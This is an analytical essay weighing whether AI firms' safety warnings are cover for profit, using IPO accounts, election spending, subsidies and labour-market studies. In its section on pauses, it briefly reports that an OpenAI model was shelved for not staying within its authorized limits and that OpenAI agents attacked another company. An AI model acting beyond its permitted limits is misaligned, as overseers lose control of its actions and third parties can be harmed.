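
Anthropic's accounts do not support the theory about profits very well. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is more than 13 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. It has to grow very fast to meet these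 commitments, and a long slowdown in AI development could make that harder.

Talk of disaster did not put investors off. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a prospectus with about 94 pages of risks, including an AI incident so damaging that the company could not insure against it. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot sue later for having been misled. The warnings are therefore poor evidence of either sincerity or a sales trick. Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* notes that the same filing promised investors "an age of miracles", which may be why they bought shares.

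Alexander's remaining argument is that a plot to profit from fear would be "incredibly dumb". The events of 2026 give him some support. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and Anthropic's prospectus lists organized opposition to data centres among the risks to its business. Kinzinger himself attributes much of that opposition to the industry's own predictions. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that, according to a criminal complaint, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman then asked the public to lower the temperature. Executives may still have planned to profit from fear, but the backlash makes it harder to explain why they would stick to that plan.

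### Lobbying on state and European laws

Birnbaum writes in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied aggressively against state AI safety rules across the United States, while Anthropic pushed for strict ones. A post on the personal site jeanne-s makes the broader charge that OpenAI has claimed to favour regulation since its founding while consistently working to prevent it. The post begins its history with the European Union's AI Act, a starting point that would fit Altman's brief threat in 2023 to leave the EU.

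This record is much more consistent with the idea that companies talk about danger to seem responsible and then oppose every law. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI wants strict rules as protection from small competitors, since it had several chances to get them.

Anthropic has supported transparency laws in several states, and by July 2026 it was saying that transparency alone was not enough. Some safety advocates accuse it of being less helpful in private, where they say it opposed whistleblower protections and letting regulators act before harm occurred. They also dispute a claim they attribute to Jack Clark, one of its founders, that New York's RAISE Act would harm small companies. If Clark did make that claim, he was objecting to the effect that free-market critics think Anthropic wants, though he may have been using small companies as an excuse to weaken a law that would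 restrict Anthropic.

### Rival committees in the 2026 elections

The companies' differences over regulation became much more expensive in 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict rules, started in August 2025 with money from Brockman and investors in OpenAI. Public First followed some months later to support candidates who want more oversight. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

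Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a slightly higher total, with $15 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped pay for the defeat of Bores, a congressional candidate who supported AI safety rules. If such rules benefited the leading companies, Brockman should have wanted Bores to win. He spent his own money, however, so the donation does not establish what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI employees protested so strongly after the race that he dropped a second donation of $25 million.

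Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit side of Public First. Anthropic (2026) says that nobody may use the money to influence an election, but the donation can still free other money for that purpose. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reports that the nonprofit also supports two committees that give money to candidates. If a group has $10 million for policy advertisements and receives another $20 million that it can spend only on such advertisements, it can move the first $10 million to elections. Policy advertisements can also help a candidate. After Anthropic's first donation, the group announced advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, that would praise her work on children's safety online.

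The donations were not much of a sacrifice either, since $40 million was about 0.12 percent of Anthropic's $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026. That would be a small price for a law, whether it kept competitors out or prevented a disaster.

Anthropic's quarrel with the government has probably hurt it more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that the government briefly shut down two of the company's models over security concerns, and that the military labelled the company a security risk, which led Anthropic to sue. Supporting a group that opposes the White House's views on AI is a poor way to seek favours from the White House, though it may have been a better way to seek them from the Democrats who won Congress in November.

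Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. One was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and SB 1047, an earlier bill on the largest models, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but it backed many people in safe seats. Opponents of regulation also need fewer victories, because a minority in the Senate can block a bill.

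Musk agreed with Amodei in September that AI development should slow down, but his election money supported the party of President Trump, who dismisses fears of an AI takeover. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Musk spent about $224 million on the party in Texas alone. He has many other interests, from taxes to rockets, but he apparently did not think AI risk was a reason to withhold his money.

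### Companies that profit from calm

People who discount warnings because of the speaker's interests should discount reassurance in the same way. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so it would lose business if they trained less. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia, Amazon and more than 200 other companies signed an open letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI signed later. The letter argued that closed models are not inherently safe, which is true. But people who download a free model still need chips to run it, so Nvidia would have good reason to sign even if the argument were false.

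Mark Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown, and his company publishes open-weight models and has been trying to catch up with the leaders. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried about extinction, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. These interests don't make them wrong. Their assurances deserve about as much weight as Amodei's warnings, and neither can replace evidence about how AI systems behave.

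Many of these interests also overlap. Nvidia helped fund Anthropic through a private sale of shares at the time of its listing. Amazon signed the letter against limits on open models while it owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic, which sells closed ones. Amazon's investments gave good reasons to expect it to take either side.

### Pauses, cancelled releases and a dropped promise

Warnings are easy to issue, so a better test is how companies act when safety costs them money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The following month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model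 after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, and by the end of November it had also delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

These decisions cost money, but fear of extinction is only one possible reason for them. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and even a selfish firm in that position would worry about lawsuits, investigations and customers who do not want an AI agent that ignores its limits. Anthropic's six-week delay is somewhat better evidence of fear of extinction because it continued after the share offering, when the company no longer had to impress buyers.

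The most awkward fact for Anthropic is that in February it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would only change which company leads, but it must have known about its competitors when it made the promise.

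On the day of the listing, Amodei similarly promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he breaks this promise, he will find it hard to blame shareholders. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a jointly owned company, and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. They could still put pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares, because it has large computing bills and may need to raise more money.

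The White House accord of 29 September is much weaker evidence. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, hence the title of the Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Executives who fear extinction signed it alongside executives who do not, and since a cynic and a true believer would both have signed, the signatures give no reason to favour either explanation. The accord also gives the signatories little protection from competitors, because newcomers don't have to follow it.

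### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule can combine evidence that points in different directions. Suppose an executive's warnings are equally likely to be a cover or sincere, and that a cynic has a 20 percent chance of having warned before he had a company, while a sincere person has an 80 percent chance. If the executive did warn that early, the odds that his warnings are a cover fall from 1:1 to 1:4. Now suppose a cynic has a 90 percent chance of continuing to build AI, and a sincere person a 50 percent chance. If the executive is still building it, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, to 0.45:1. That is a 31 percent chance that the warnings are a cover.

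All of these numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Change to the example | Chance of cover |
|---|---|
| No change | 31% |
| Start with a 75 percent chance of cover | 57% |
| A cynic has a 50 percent chance of warning early | 53% |
| A sincere person is as likely as a cynic to keep building | 20% |
| Add costly delays, with a 30 percent chance from a cynic and 60 percent from a sincere person | 18% |
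| Count three leaders' early warnings as independent evidence of a shared plot | 3% |

Alexander's confidence is close to that in the last row, but that calculation is a mistake. Amodei, Altman and Musk moved in overlapping circles and may have picked up the worry from one another, so their three early warnings provide less than three times as much evidence as one.

The number for continued building is also open to dispute, because people who fear AI disagree about whether to keep working on it. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling worried people and companies to stop on their own. He thinks that if no global pause comes, the world's best remaining chance is AI companies that take the danger seriously. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, saying that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason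 not to stop. Continued building is weak evidence about motive if Alexander's view is common among sincere people in the industry, but strong evidence if Mowshowitz's is.

The example also has a deeper flaw: it treats cover and sincerity as alternatives, though an executive can have both motives. Suppose an executive is equally likely to be purely cynical, purely sincere or a mix of the two. An executive with mixed motives would have an 80 percent chance of having warned early, the same as the sincere one, and a 90 percent chance of continuing to build, the same as the cynic. After the same two pieces of evidence, the probabilities are 14 percent for pure cynicism, 31 percent for pure sincerity and 55 percent for mixed motives.

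On these numbers, there is an 86 percent chance that the executive believes his own warning and a 69 percent chance that self-interest affects what he does about it. A senator who accepted these numbers would take his fear seriously but ask someone other than the executive to draft the bill.

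## What AI firms obtain from governments, and by which arguments

The federal safety bills that critics suspect would protect large AI companies have not become law. But AI companies and their suppliers already receive tax exemptions, land, loans and export licences from governments, some worth billions of dollars a year. These favours are a good test of the claim that talk of AI risk is cover for rent-seeking, because they show which arguments have persuaded governments to grant them.

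Governments have long supported industries they consider important, a practice economists call industrial policy. Three questions help distinguish it from cronyism. Could any qualified company compete for the support? Did the government publish the terms, including who receives how much? Does the public get something it would not otherwise have had?

Suppose a health ministry offers $200 million to whichever company will build a vaccine factory and sell the doses at the lowest price, and then publishes the contract. This subsidy passes all three tests. It would fail all three if the minister secretly gave the money to a friend who was going to build the factory anyway. Most favours to AI companies fall between these two cases.

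### Tax exemptions for data centres

The best-documented favours come from US states. News From The States reports that 38 of them offer tax incentives specifically for data centres, typically exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. Some local governments add property tax breaks. Those in Boardman, a small Oregon city, have saved Amazon more than $435 million so far, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Several States Didn’t Report Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks, Study Says* (2026).

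*State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (Bloomberg Government, April 2025) put the cost of these tax breaks at about $3.1 billion a year across ten states. A year later, three states alone reported losing more than $5 billion: $2.5 billion in Georgia, $1.94 billion in Virginia and $1 billion in Texas (WRHI, 2026). These later figures come from a study by Good Jobs First, which wants to end the tax breaks but relied on the states' own reports.

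Legislators had not expected the exemptions to cost so much. In 2023 Texas predicted that its exemption would cost about $130 million in 2025, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026) notes. Georgia raised its estimate for 2026 more than sevenfold, and its local governments stand to lose another $1.1 billion, according to AutoInformed.

States offered these exemptions to attract investment and jobs. Many of the laws date from a time when data centres were much smaller. Illinois, for example, gave its exemption to six projects in 2020 (Fortune, 2026), two years before ChatGPT appeared. Fear of AI is therefore very unlikely to have persuaded the legislators who wrote those older laws.

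Defenders deny that the exemptions are subsidies. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and rightly, because taxing both a bakery's oven and its bread makes customers pay tax twice. But a state that already exempted every company's servers would not need a special law for data centres. The exemption favours Amazon if Amazon pays no sales tax on the servers in its data centre while a hospital pays sales tax on its own.

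The public return on tax breaks depends on how many data centres companies would have built without them. Moore (2026), in *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, reports signs that much of the construction would go ahead anyway. Suppose a state's tax breaks save ten data centres $100 million each, and eight of the ten would have come anyway. The state reports a loss of $1 billion, but it has lost only $800 million, because the other two would not have come and so would have paid it nothing. It has therefore given up $400 million for each data centre it attracted.

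A state that ended its exemption alone might lose those two data centres to a neighbour, but if all 38 states ended theirs together, companies would have far fewer places to go. Competition between states therefore helps companies keep money the states could otherwise collect.

Governments publish less about the terms of these exemptions than about the other benefits AI firms obtain. Good Jobs First found that only 11 of the 36 states with data center subsidies name the companies that receive them, according to Business Report's *State subsidies for data centers are often concealed*. Developers often use code names, subsidiaries and confidentiality agreements. Voters in the other 25 states can't easily check whether a company that got an exemption also gave money to the governor.

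### Federal land, loans and contracts

West (2026) listed the main federal favours in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate banking committee in June. The Department of Energy has identified 16 federal sites for data centres and plans to let companies use valuable genetic data from its laboratories. The government has backed a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. Congress provided $1 billion for AI in a 2025 budget law.

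A $1 billion government loan is worth less to the borrower than a $1 billion gift. If private lenders would have charged 8 percent a year and the government charges 5 percent, the borrower saves $30 million a year while it owes the full amount. If the plant succeeds, the public gets its money back with interest, and perhaps more electricity, but it bears the loss if the borrower fails.

The main argument for federal help is rivalry with China. President Trump announced his AI plan in July 2025 between signs that read "Winning the AI Race", and promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world. Glickman, Kak and West (2026) object in *The Great AI Grift* that this argument makes any limit on the companies look unpatriotic.

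Glickman and colleagues compare it with the 1980s, when American chip makers warned Washington that Japanese competition threatened national security. The Reagan administration and its successors gave them subsidies, antitrust exemptions and help in foreign markets. Glickman and colleagues think this let Intel dominate the industry and then stagnate. Intel also made many mistakes of its own, so government help may not be the main cause of its stagnation. The episode still shows that an industry can win an antitrust exemption by pointing to a foreign rival, without claiming that its own product is dangerous.

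The government also buys AI. A contract is an ordinary purchase if agencies compare several bids and pay a fair price. But Trump's plan rules out "woke" models, which gives officials room to favour companies whose politics they like. The military's decision to label Anthropic a security risk also raises the worry that a company could lose business by quarrelling with the White House.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

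In November 2025 people argued fiercely over a favour the government never granted. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. It needed to borrow a great deal of money.

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop", a promise to cover lenders' losses if the borrower could not pay. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied, "Exactly." She argued that AI was "almost a national strategic asset" in the competition with China, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Call Your Congresscritters* (2025).

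Suppose a bank lends $10 billion for a data centre and sees a 10 percent chance of losing half of it. Its expected loss is $500 million, and it will charge enough interest to cover that. If the government guarantees the loan, the bank can charge much less. Taxpayers then carry the expected loss, even though the government has not yet spent anything.

Friar retracted the remark the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. On 6 November Altman wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed (Dataconomy, 2025). Officials again ruled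 out a backstop the next day (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) agreed with Sacks that no technology company is too big to fail, because failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. This argument is persuasive if one company fails, but less so if several fail together, which could happen because AI companies invest in one another, buy from the same chip makers and borrow from some of the same lenders.

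Altman's denial was also narrower than it sounded, because OpenAI had asked the White House for other kinds of help nine days before Friar spoke. Warren (2026), a letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren, quotes the request. OpenAI wanted the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and server makers. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including those that make parts for the electricity grid.

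Those guarantees were for suppliers, so Altman did not contradict the letter. But he had not given up the tax credit, which could be worth much more than a guarantee. If the whole cost of the $10 billion data centre qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion, seven times the expected loss that a guarantee would have covered.

The AI Now Institute replied that the government was "already bailing out the AI industry" through public funds and changes to regulation. "Bailout" is the wrong word for most of this. A bailout rescues a company that cannot pay its debts, and nothing on West's list did that for an AI developer. The institute's claim that the public carries costs and risks is better supported. Pension funds have invested in data centres, for instance, so ordinary workers would share the losses if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

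The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. West cites a finding that wholesale prices near data centres rose by as much as 267 percent in five years. The National Taxpayers Union cites an analysis in which electricity in 2025 averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centres and 14.39 cents in the other states. Both could be right, because a statewide average can hide a sharp rise in one area, and companies may choose states where power was already cheap.

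In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly offering a private version of what Friar had described, a $250 billion guarantee so that OpenAI could lease a data centre in Ohio. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* notes that Nvidia would be helping its customer buy more of its chips. But if OpenAI failed, Nvidia's shareholders would bear the first loss instead of taxpayers.

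### Chip exports and public shareholdings

Since January 2026, companies allowed to sell certain AI chips to China have had to give the US government a share of the proceeds, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The government published the rule and the public gets some money, but officials approve sales case by case, which leaves room for favouritism.

The payment is also hard to justify on security grounds. Paying the US Treasury does not make a sale safer if it would help China's army, and there is no security reason to restrict a harmless sale. The administration argues more broadly that America wins if the whole world depends on its technology. But Dario Amodei, the best-known executive who warns about AI, uses the same rivalry with China to argue for tighter limits on chip sales.

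The government has also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it invested $8.9 billion in Intel for a 9.9 percent stake, to support domestic chip making and national security. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was worth roughly $41 billion by the following autumn, down from a peak of $61 billion. The public still had a paper gain of about $32 billion, far more than most subsidies return.

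The deal does worse on the other two tests. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and days later announced that he had suggested the government take a stake and the executive had agreed. No other chip maker could bid for the money. The administration has bought stakes in at least 41 companies without approval from Congress, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, often on terms written for that company alone.

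Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government, as an Intel shareholder, to a referee with a financial interest in one of the teams. If a new regulation shifted $10 billion of market value from a rival to Intel, the government's shares would gain almost $1 billion in value, even though the country would be no richer.

Nvidia's recent history fits the definition of crony capitalism more closely. On 23 November 2026 its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. The White House had reportedly lobbied hard for his return, and Trump said Huang was essential to America's lead over China. A day later Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia too. Whatever Huang's merits, other executives will have noticed that it helps to be close to the president.

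A public stake in the AI developers themselves could serve a different purpose. Altman reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and suggested that other leading companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund. At OpenAI's early 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake would have been worth about $43 billion. In an October 2026 interview, Trump said "I might" about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax payable in the largest AI companies' shares, with the returns going to citizens.

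Such a fund would give people without investments some of the income from AI. It would also give the government a reason to rescue the companies it held stakes in, and perhaps to regulate them gently. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* raises both worries. If the fund held equal stakes in every large developer, the government would have no financial reason to favour one over another, but the fund would still profit from keeping newcomers out.

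### Officials' own investments

The most direct accusation of cronyism concerns Sacks. Glickman and colleagues write that he kept stakes in nearly 450 companies that his policies would help and gave others in the industry access to the White House. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, used to be an executive at the AI company Scale AI, but having worked there does not mean he has a financial stake in it.

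The number of companies is a poor measure of how much Sacks could gain. Stakes of $10,000 in each of 450 companies would total $4.5 million, and a single large stake could be worth more. His accusers oppose his policies and do not identify a decision he made to raise the value of a particular holding. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the size of each stake, any ethics waivers, and a record of the decisions he took part in.

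Even so, the stakes are a reason to treat Sacks's attacks on Amodei and Altman with as much caution as their warnings.

In a November 2025 letter to Sacks and Kratsios, Warren wrote that AI executives and donors had given millions of dollars towards Trump's new White House ballroom, and asked whether the administration had discussed a backstop with AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She said that Sacks had not replied by late January. The donations and the lack of a reply do not establish a bargain, but officials could have reduced suspicion by publishing records of their meetings.

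### Which arguments worked

Companies would also benefit if the federal government stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such enforcement, but the White House kept pursuing the idea. Part of the reason is the argument for one national rule, but Glickman and colleagues see the race with China as a factor here too.

| Favour | Main argument | Open competition? | Published terms? | Public return |
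|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tax exemptions | Growth and jobs | Mostly, for large data centres | Few states name recipients | Investment, some of which would have come anyway |
| Federal land and loans | Rivalry with China | Varies | Partly | Loan repayments, possibly more electricity |
| Chip export licences | Rivalry with China | Case by case | Yes | A share of sales |
| Intel stake | National security and manufacturing | No | Partly | Paper gain of about $32 billion |
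| Override of state laws (not yet won) | Rivalry with China, simpler rules | All developers would benefit | Yes, if Congress passes a law | Lower compliance costs, less local protection |

AI companies won large subsidies by promising to build faster, and safety is not the main argument for any of these favours. Warnings of catastrophe would probably have made most of them harder to win, because a governor will not want to give up $1 billion to attract an industry that might kill people. Dean Baker predicted in The National Memo that fear of extinction would bring the companies subsidies, but they were already receiving these large ones.

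Warnings about AI risk could still help companies indirectly. Emily Bender argued that they make AI seem more powerful, and if so, they would strengthen a company's request for money to beat China. But promises to cure cancer also make AI seem more powerful, without frightening anyone. To support the claim that the warnings are cover for rent-seeking, a critic would need to find an official who granted a favour because of them.

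The best places to look for AI firms using safety to obtain something from governments are Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver and Anthropic's draft safety bill, but neither has succeeded so far. For now, people who worry about crony capitalism have more reason to question the argument about the race with China, with which the industry has already obtained land, loans and a president's help in choosing a chief executive.

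## What AI has done so far to jobs, wages and wealth

Tax exemptions and cheap loans make AI companies richer at the public's expense, but critics who put inequality first usually worry more about lost jobs and falling pay. American inequality was already high when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, for reasons that include weaker unions and earlier automation. AI is responsible only for changes since then that would not have happened without it. The best evidence of such changes concerns young office workers in the United States, and economists disagree about how to interpret it.

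### How economists measure exposure

Few employers publish how they use AI, so economists mostly estimate which jobs it could affect. They start from O*NET, an American government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A widely used index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. Tasks that reach that threshold only with extra software built around the model count half. If a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, of which four qualify with the model alone and two need the extra software, bookkeeping scores 0.5.

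A high score does not mean that workers will lose their jobs. A firm whose programmers work twice as fast could dismiss half of them, or it could sell twice as much software. The score also doesn't show whether anyone in the occupation uses AI. Some researchers measure actual use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which counts conversations with Claude about each kind of task and separates those in which people hand the task over from those in which they work on it with Claude's help. The index covers only one company's customers, and Claude classifies the conversations. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) takes a third approach, based on how much a job depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and seldom write down.

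Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* explains that several prominent studies combine such scores with employment records to see how exposed occupations have fared. This method can mislead, because exposed occupations may have done badly for reasons other than AI.

### The gap for young workers

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a time, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew about 10 percent. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed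 occupations had 89 left, 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Firms were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, while those already in them left less often than before.

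The best reason to suspect that AI has reduced young workers' employment is that it fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude. No such pattern appeared in occupations where people mainly use Claude as a helper, though more recent usage data make that result less clear.

The 19 percent figure compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it is not a count of lost jobs. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten become electricians instead of programmers, the totals are 90 and 110. Exposed jobs are then 18 percent behind, although nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent, which is still a poor result because employment grew in every older age group.

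Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their own checks give some reasons to doubt that it did. Before adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points. Something else may have hurt graduates' jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also have removed part of AI's effect.

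Timing is another difficulty, because exposed occupations had been declining since mid-2020, after a boom early in the pandemic. They fell about 30 points from that peak. Of those, 13 only reversed the boom, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their level in 2018 and 2019. Most of that 17-point fall came after ChatGPT.

The most serious doubt is whether the gap is as large nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and a 2.2-point gap could be due to chance. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy, so its trend may be real for those firms but much weaker elsewhere.

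### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the fall in junior hiring to working from home. Beginners are harder to supervise and train remotely, so remote firms have more reason to hire experienced workers. In research the paper cites, software engineers received 18.3 percent more feedback when they sat near their colleagues.

Lambert and Schindler collected records of 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Junior hires had fallen 12 to 26 percent below their earlier average, depending on the country, while senior hires had risen. It is hard to tell whether AI caused this, because largely the same occupations are exposed to AI and suited to remote work. The rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of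 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

To separate the effect of AI exposure from that of remote work, a statistician compares occupations that are similar in one but differ in the other. Lawyers and family therapists, for example, can often work from home but have relatively low AI exposure, while bank tellers and receptionists have high exposure and must work on site. The table gives the change in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for occupations or firms one standard deviation more exposed than average.

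| Exposure | Comparison | Measured alone | Allowing for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | States and occupations | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | States and occupations | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work | Firms | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI | Firms | −1.59 | −0.45 |

By these figures, remote work explains most of the apparent effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced their junior share by about one percentage point more than similar firms. They had no equally good record of which firms had adopted AI, so they could not run the same test for AI.

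Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with payroll data and found that allowing for remote work reduced the 18-point shortfall only to 15 points. They think the results differ because the two studies use different data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and classify new hires as junior by their position and work history, whereas the payroll study groups workers by age. A 40-year-old who retrains as a programmer could therefore count as junior in Lambert and Schindler's study but as an older worker in the payroll study.

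Other evidence points more to remote work than to AI as the cause of young workers' difficulties. Unemployment among graduates under 29 has risen from 3.1 to 3.7 percent since the pandemic. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64 percent of that rise, or about 0.4 percentage points, to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than others, but saw no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

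In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming dates the decline in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler, whose chart he uses, date the break to late 2022, so the chart alone is weak evidence against AI as the cause. But even late 2022 seems too early for AI to be responsible, since few companies reorganized their hiring within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI in September 2023. However, an early start cannot explain why the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026.

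Deming also thinks remote work made junior jobs easier for AI to do. Once a company has turned a junior job into written instructions and shared files so that someone can do it from home, a language model can do more of it too. If that job then disappears, the loss can't be cleanly attributed to either remote work or AI alone.

### Graduates looking for work

If AI were keeping large numbers of graduates out of work, their unemployment should have jumped in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a jump in the government's monthly household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer, they compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years.

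Unemployment among young US college graduates was 7.3 percent, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). That was within the range of the previous four summers, from 6.3 percent in 2022 to 7.8 percent in 2024. The rate had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not started. Including them added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

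The result does not rule out a modest effect or contradict the payroll study. If a graduate who wanted to be an analyst waits tables instead, employment in exposed occupations is lower but unemployment is no higher, though she may earn less for years.

In June 2026, unemployment was 5.7 percent for recent graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1 percent for all workers, according to New York Fed figures reported in KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees. It takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause, since those without degrees are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That argument is weaker if AI also hurts workers without degrees, and *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that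 the decline in exposed occupations fell on young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates in them rose.

Studies of individual companies disagree even more. The payments company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs examined more than 21,000 American firms and found that those that invested most in AI grew their entry-level headcount by 12 percent in the two years after adoption, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum found that firms adopting AI cut early-career hiring by 22 percent from 2023, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*.

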